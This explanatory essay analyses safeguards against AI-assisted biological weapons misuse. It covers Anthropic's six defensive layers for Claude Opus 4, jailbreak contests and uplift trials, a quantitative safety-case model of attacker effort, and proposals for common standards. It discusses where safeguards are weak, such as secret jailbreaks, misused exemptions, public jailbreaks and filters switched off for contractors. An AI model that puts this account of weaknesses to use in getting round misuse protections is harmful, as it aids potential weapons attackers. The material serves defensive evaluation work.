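To address substitution, FAR.AI proposes a minimum that every company should meet. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards requires that no known or easily found combination of the listed techniques reliably produces dangerous help in the five domains. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail it. FAR.AI built the standard from defences that other developers already use and have described publicly, so a company that falls short can't reasonably claim that the problem is unsolved. The recommended defences include separate input and output filters, monitors that read the model's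 reasoning, and probes on its internal activations. Governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet the standard.

This standard covers only attacks that don't adapt, so a model that met it could still be insecure. But if Grok and Gemini met it, attackers would lose their two easiest targets among the leading hosted models, which could prevent more harm than another improvement to Claude's filters.

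The standard would do much less about open-weight models, whose users can leave out the filters and monitors. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the Cognitive Revolution's introduction to an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, describes him as newly optimistic about layered defences for hosted models. For open models, he puts more hope in filtering the training data and in GRAM, which stores sensitive knowledge in removable parts of a model. Both would reduce what an attacker gains by switching to an open model, though only for models released from now on.

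## From blocked attempts to prevented harm: the argument for Claude Opus 4's safeguards

A filter that blocks 99% of attacks may prevent less than 99% of the harm. Most of the people it stops may have had no chance of building a weapon, and the few who get through may be the most capable. A company deciding whether to release a model therefore needs an argument that connects its test results to real-world harm. Anthropic published one in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models had.

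### The threat Anthropic planned for

Anthropic's safety policy requires stricter levels of protection for more capable models. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. At first the new classifiers covered only biological weapons.

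One reason for concern was a trial in which participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). The ratio of 2.5 was just below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, and every participant still made critical mistakes.

The policy requires safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets this as a requirement to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and rejects stricter readings that would require blocking every path. The experts Anthropic consulted expected a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The safeguards therefore mainly target universal jailbreaks that leave the model's abilities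 largely intact.

Much of the argument depends on that expectation. In the trial, two days with the unprotected model greatly improved the plans, so an attacker might get a good plan in one weekend and carry it out alone. Anthropic accepts that its safeguards offer less assurance in that case, but replies that someone working for months would gain far more from continuing advice. That is plausible because laboratory work goes wrong in ways a written plan can't cover, but the trial tested only written plans, so it can't confirm this.

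### Six layers and their evidence

Anthropic added six measures to the model's existing refusal training.

| Layer | What it does | Evidence in May 2025 | Position in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls | Exempt vetted users from the classifiers | A description of the vetting | Up to 10,000 exemptions at one life sciences company and a few hundred elsewhere, plus a separate product for US government users with security clearance |
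| Real-time classifiers | Block harmful requests and answers | Contests and automated tests | Repeated changes |
| Offline monitoring | Looks for jailbreaks afterwards, using slower but better classifiers | No public figures | Low priority, because Anthropic found it hard to act on the results |
| Bug bounty | Pays outsiders for universal jailbreaks | A few jailbreaks, all with known fixes | Top payment up from $26,000 to $45,000; more than 100 active participants a month |
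| Threat intelligence | Searches forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys | No public figures | No universal jailbreaks found |
| Rapid response | Retrains the classifiers on new jailbreaks | A 20-fold drop in successful attacks in one test | Slower repairs than Anthropic had hoped |

Of these six, only the classifiers stop a harmful answer as it happens. Monitoring, the bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response limit how long a flaw in the classifiers goes unfixed.

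The main evidence for the classifiers was the public contest described earlier. Each of the four people who got answers to all eight questions needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. After getting seven answers, they still needed at least three more hours to get the last one, so their jailbreaks didn't transfer easily from one question to the next.

But the classifiers on Opus 4 were smaller than those in the contest and had a lower target for false positives, both of which could make them easier to evade. Anthropic therefore tested them on successful attacks recorded in an earlier bounty. They blocked 98.3% of the attacks, compared with 93.1% for an older system that had withstood thousands of hours of human testing. This is encouraging, but replaying recorded attacks doesn't test whether attackers could adapt to the new classifiers.

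The test of rapid response had a similar weakness. Anthropic sorted about 16,000 red-teaming prompts by date, had a language model write variations on the earlier half, and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%, but those attacks came from the same red-teaming exercise as the earlier ones and probably resembled them. Anthropic reports that the method helps less against unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak. Building the new classifier took under an hour and checking it another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. The share of harmless questions wrongly blocked also rose, from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of difficult biology questions.

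### The case for imperfect layers

Anthropic's main worry was a universal jailbreak that anyone could find with a web search, as they could for most AI models at the time. It argued that the classifiers would make such jailbreaks rare, that it would soon hear of any that became public, and that it could usually fix them quickly. It forecast that an effective public jailbreak would be available on at most 10–20% of days.

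The protection this gives depends on how an attacker uses the model. Under the forecast, an attacker would have access on up to 7 to 14 days of a ten-week project. An attacker who already knew what to ask could save the questions for those days, but one whose experiment had just failed might have to wait for advice before continuing. The forecast is therefore most reassuring if troubleshooting is the hard part of the project.

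An attacker could also find a private jailbreak, buy one, misuse a trusted customer's exemption, steal the model's weights or rely on harmless-looking questions. Anthropic judged all of these unlikely. A private jailbreak, for example, would not stay useful for long unless the attacker found it well before the bounty hunters did.

The layers are weakest against attackers who keep their jailbreaks secret, because bounties and threat intelligence find only jailbreaks that somebody reveals. Offline monitoring was the layer best placed to find secret ones, but Anthropic has since given it less priority. Anthropic notes, however, that many known jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing one may also stop others that nobody has reported.

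### An uplift trial with a real jailbreak

Anthropic also tested whether a working jailbreak would help a novice. It recruited 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience and divided them into three equal groups. Each person had up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. One group had only internet search, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had a protected model plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans.

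The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than the other two. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with only the internet, even though Anthropic gave the jailbreak group an extra day because of technical problems. This evidence is unusually direct because the trial measured what people achieved rather than whether a filter blocked a prompt.

However, the trial had only eight people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against applying the result to other jailbreaks. That warning matters more now because Zhu and colleagues found in 2026 that newer Claude models lose much less of their ability when jailbroken.

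### Turning effort into expected harm

Anthropic considered the risk too uncertain to quantify reliably. In the same month, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) described how a developer could estimate it anyway. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns novices with less than $30,000 who need at least two weeks to attempt large-scale harm.

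The developer first measures how long it takes to get round the safeguards. Skilled testers work through a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many they get answered over time. It measures account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have little time left to look for jailbreaks. The testers keep their accounts but learn when they would have been banned, and the developer adds a time penalty. Another team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and the developer uses that time to set the penalty.

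The test also has to account for repairs to the filters. In the example, the developer retrains its filters every 24 hours, while a real attacker can use only a few answers a day. A tester who used one jailbreak to answer every question in an afternoon would make the retraining look useless, so during the test the developer also retrains after every three successful answers.

The next step is to estimate how many attackers would persist. Let *a* be the number of attempts a year, *D* the damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long people keep trying, and *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*. The expected damage per year is

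*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The developer calculates this once for a world without its model and once for a world with the protected model. The difference is the harm the model adds. Safeguards change *p*. If getting the necessary answers requires an extra time *E*, then

*p*_protected(*t* + *E*) = *p*_unprotected(*t*)

Attackers can therefore still reach the same chance of success, but they need longer to do it, and some give up first.

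### An invented example

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose 1,000 people start a project, and half of those remaining give up every ten weeks. Anyone who finishes has a 5% chance of success. The work takes 50 weeks without AI and 20 weeks with an unprotected model.

With the protected model, finding a jailbreak takes two weeks and replacing a banned account takes one. The company fixes each jailbreak after four weeks of use, so the attacker needs five jailbreaks for 20 weeks of work. The project then takes 20 + 5 × 3 = 35 weeks.

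| Situation | Weeks needed | People who finish | Successes | Successes added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 31 | 1.6 | |
| Unprotected model | 20 | 250 | 12.5 | 10.9 |
| Protected model | 35 | 88 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Replacing an account takes twice as long | 40 | 63 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Finding a jailbreak takes twice as long | 45 | 44 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Company fixes jailbreaks twice as fast | 50 | 31 | 1.6 | 0 |
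| Company never fixes the first jailbreak | 23 | 203 | 10.2 | 8.6 |

The safeguards prevent about 74% of the harm the model would otherwise add, even though everyone who persists eventually gets past them. Safeguards can therefore greatly reduce harm even when the attack success rate for people who persist is 100%.

The speed of repairs matters most among the safeguards. Fixing jailbreaks twice as fast doubles the attacker's work of finding new ones and replacing accounts, which in this example removes all of the model's advantage. Without repairs, the attacker needs to find only one jailbreak and can use it throughout. The 50 hours in Anthropic's contest amount to two weeks of work at 25 hours a week, which would hardly deter someone planning to spend months on a project.

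The result also depends on how long attackers persist. If half the remaining attackers gave up every 20 weeks instead of every ten, the protected model would add 6.0 successes instead of 2.9. Total harm rises in proportion to the number of people who start, though the share prevented stays the same. If experts can't say whether ten or 1,000 people a year would try, their estimate of total harm is uncertain by a factor of 100, however carefully the company tests its filters. The calculation also assumes that a blocked attacker has no equally good model to switch to.

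Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They accept that some of its assumptions, such as the independence of attempts, are false, and they advise developers to choose cautious values. But choosing cautious values at every step can produce a false alarm and burden a company for no benefit.

### Few known attackers

Any such estimate is hard to check, mainly because there are so few real cases. Anthropic describes AI-assisted attacks with these weapons as "not yet empirically established". A sceptic could conclude that the danger is tiny with or without safeguards.

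Some people do ask for such help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A news report carried by WDBO mentions unnamed users who sought help with research that could have led to biological weapons, including one who asked about making a virus more harmful. These cases don't show how many of the users could have completed a weapon, or how many others Anthropic missed.

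Defenders of the safeguards reply that even a small risk matters when the damage could be enormous. Anthropic cites an estimate that Covid-19 reduced economic output by $13.8 trillion. If AI raised the yearly chance of a comparable disaster by one in 10,000, the expected cost would be about $1.4 billion a year. That would justify considerable spending on filters, but the one-in-10,000 figure is a guess that nobody has measured, and a different guess could justify spending far more or far less.

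### Whether testers resemble attackers

Red-teamers differ from attackers in ways that could bias the estimate in either direction. They are usually better at jailbreaking than novices. But they may get bored, and red-teamers who are employees with shares in the company have a reason not to delay a release.

Clymer and colleagues suggest hiring skilled outsiders as testers, paying them for success and replacing those who do badly. They would also let testers choose the easiest questions and buy jailbreaks on the black market. These rules should make the test harsher than an attack by a typical novice, but it still wouldn't represent an attack by a well-funded group, which the safety case leaves out.

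Payment also matters because someone who finds a jailbreak can sell it elsewhere. For 50 hours' work, Anthropic's original top bounty of $26,000 came to $520 an hour. The company watches black-market prices because a higher offer could undermine the bounty programme. It has also automated some of the search for jailbreaks. An October 2026 update to Anthropic's safety goals describes a red-teaming system that the company compared with human bounty hunters on the same eight biology questions.

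### When a jailbreak becomes public

Once a jailbreak is published, attackers don't have to find one themselves. In the invented example, if others posted new jailbreaks as fast as the company fixed the old ones, attackers would lose time only to account bans, and the model would add 7.3 successes instead of 2.9.

Clymer and colleagues reply that long projects give the developer time to react. They simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards and found that, with their example settings, risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level. Their hypothetical developer promises to respond within one month, by restricting access to the model if nothing else works. The simulation assumes that news of the failure doesn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic. The team also acknowledges that the argument fails for harms that take only days to carry out.

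As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak of these classifiers since their launch in May 2025, which was better than it had forecast. But it took longer than it had hoped to fix the ones that bounty hunters and other testers reported privately. This delay is worrying because the argument depends heavily on quick fixes.

### Anthropic as its own examiner

Anthropic chose the threat, interpreted the standard, ran most of the tests and decided it had passed. In February 2026 it rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In that rating, Anthropic did not consider the contractors' conversations mentioned earlier, for which the classifiers were still off.

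Constantin reports that about 50,000 people had this access, and that many of the firms that hired them could not have screened out even an unsophisticated attacker. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging. Anthropic later used a model to search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, but all except 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clear misuse. Anthropic still raised its rating for February to "low" and said that other, similar problems had become more likely.

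In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, this failure belongs under a separate claim, that the safeguards will stay in place. They support that claim partly by arguing that nobody outside the company is likely to be able to remove the safeguards. Here the company itself had switched them off, so anyone who could get a job with one of the contractors did not need to spend time on a jailbreak.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) welcomes the disclosure but doubts that Anthropic would notice every such failure. He points out that the company had overlooked unintended internet access during tests until problems at OpenAI prompted a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an outside review of the risk reports but had not done so by August.

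Anthropic lets outsiders test parts of the system. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers found blind spots, built an automated attack that produced a universal jailbreak, and questioned the company's evidence and plans for responding. FAR.AI's leaderboard is another check that Anthropic doesn't control. Both are valuable, but finding jailbreaks tests only part of the argument. An outside reviewer would also need to examine exemptions, repair times and any traffic that bypasses the filters.

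### Other companies and a common standard

OpenAI took a similar approach with a product that can browse the web and run code. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the company treated the system as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that it was. Under its *Preparedness Framework v2*, OpenAI may release such a model only once safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. The company's layered safeguards include automated monitors, human review and account suspensions, according to *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*.

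Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases that rely on a model's inability to help cause harm from those that rely on safeguards. Only the second kind is available once a model has dangerous abilities. But the company initially published little evidence that its own safeguards work. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an outside comparison, found almost no detail from Google DeepMind. It found decent evidence of robustness from Anthropic and OpenAI, though not a complete safety case.

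Even the industry's own association doesn't recommend a particular set of layers. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) explains that researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks. In 2026, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* made seven recommendations for closing this gap:

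- Companies should report results on shared tests, broken down by type of biological risk and with false-positive rates. They should also report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and what the model can do afterwards.
- They should assess each major way of using a model separately, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.
- They should state how safeguards will become stricter as a model's uplift grows, and how new findings will change their assessment.
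- They should give vetted researchers access to more capable versions, with extra oversight wherever they relax the restrictions.

Reporting both bypass rates and remaining capability, as requested, would make results such as Anthropic's uplift trial easier to compare. Assessing each platform separately might also have exposed the gap in the contractors' filters, but only if Anthropic had included a system that its customers never used.

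GovAI adds that current evaluations focus on the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. It proposes combining all these measures into "safeguard levels" that would show which kinds of attacker a product can withstand. A single level would be easier for a regulator to use than a collection of success rates. To be useful, it would have to account for repair times, which a test on the day of release can't measure.
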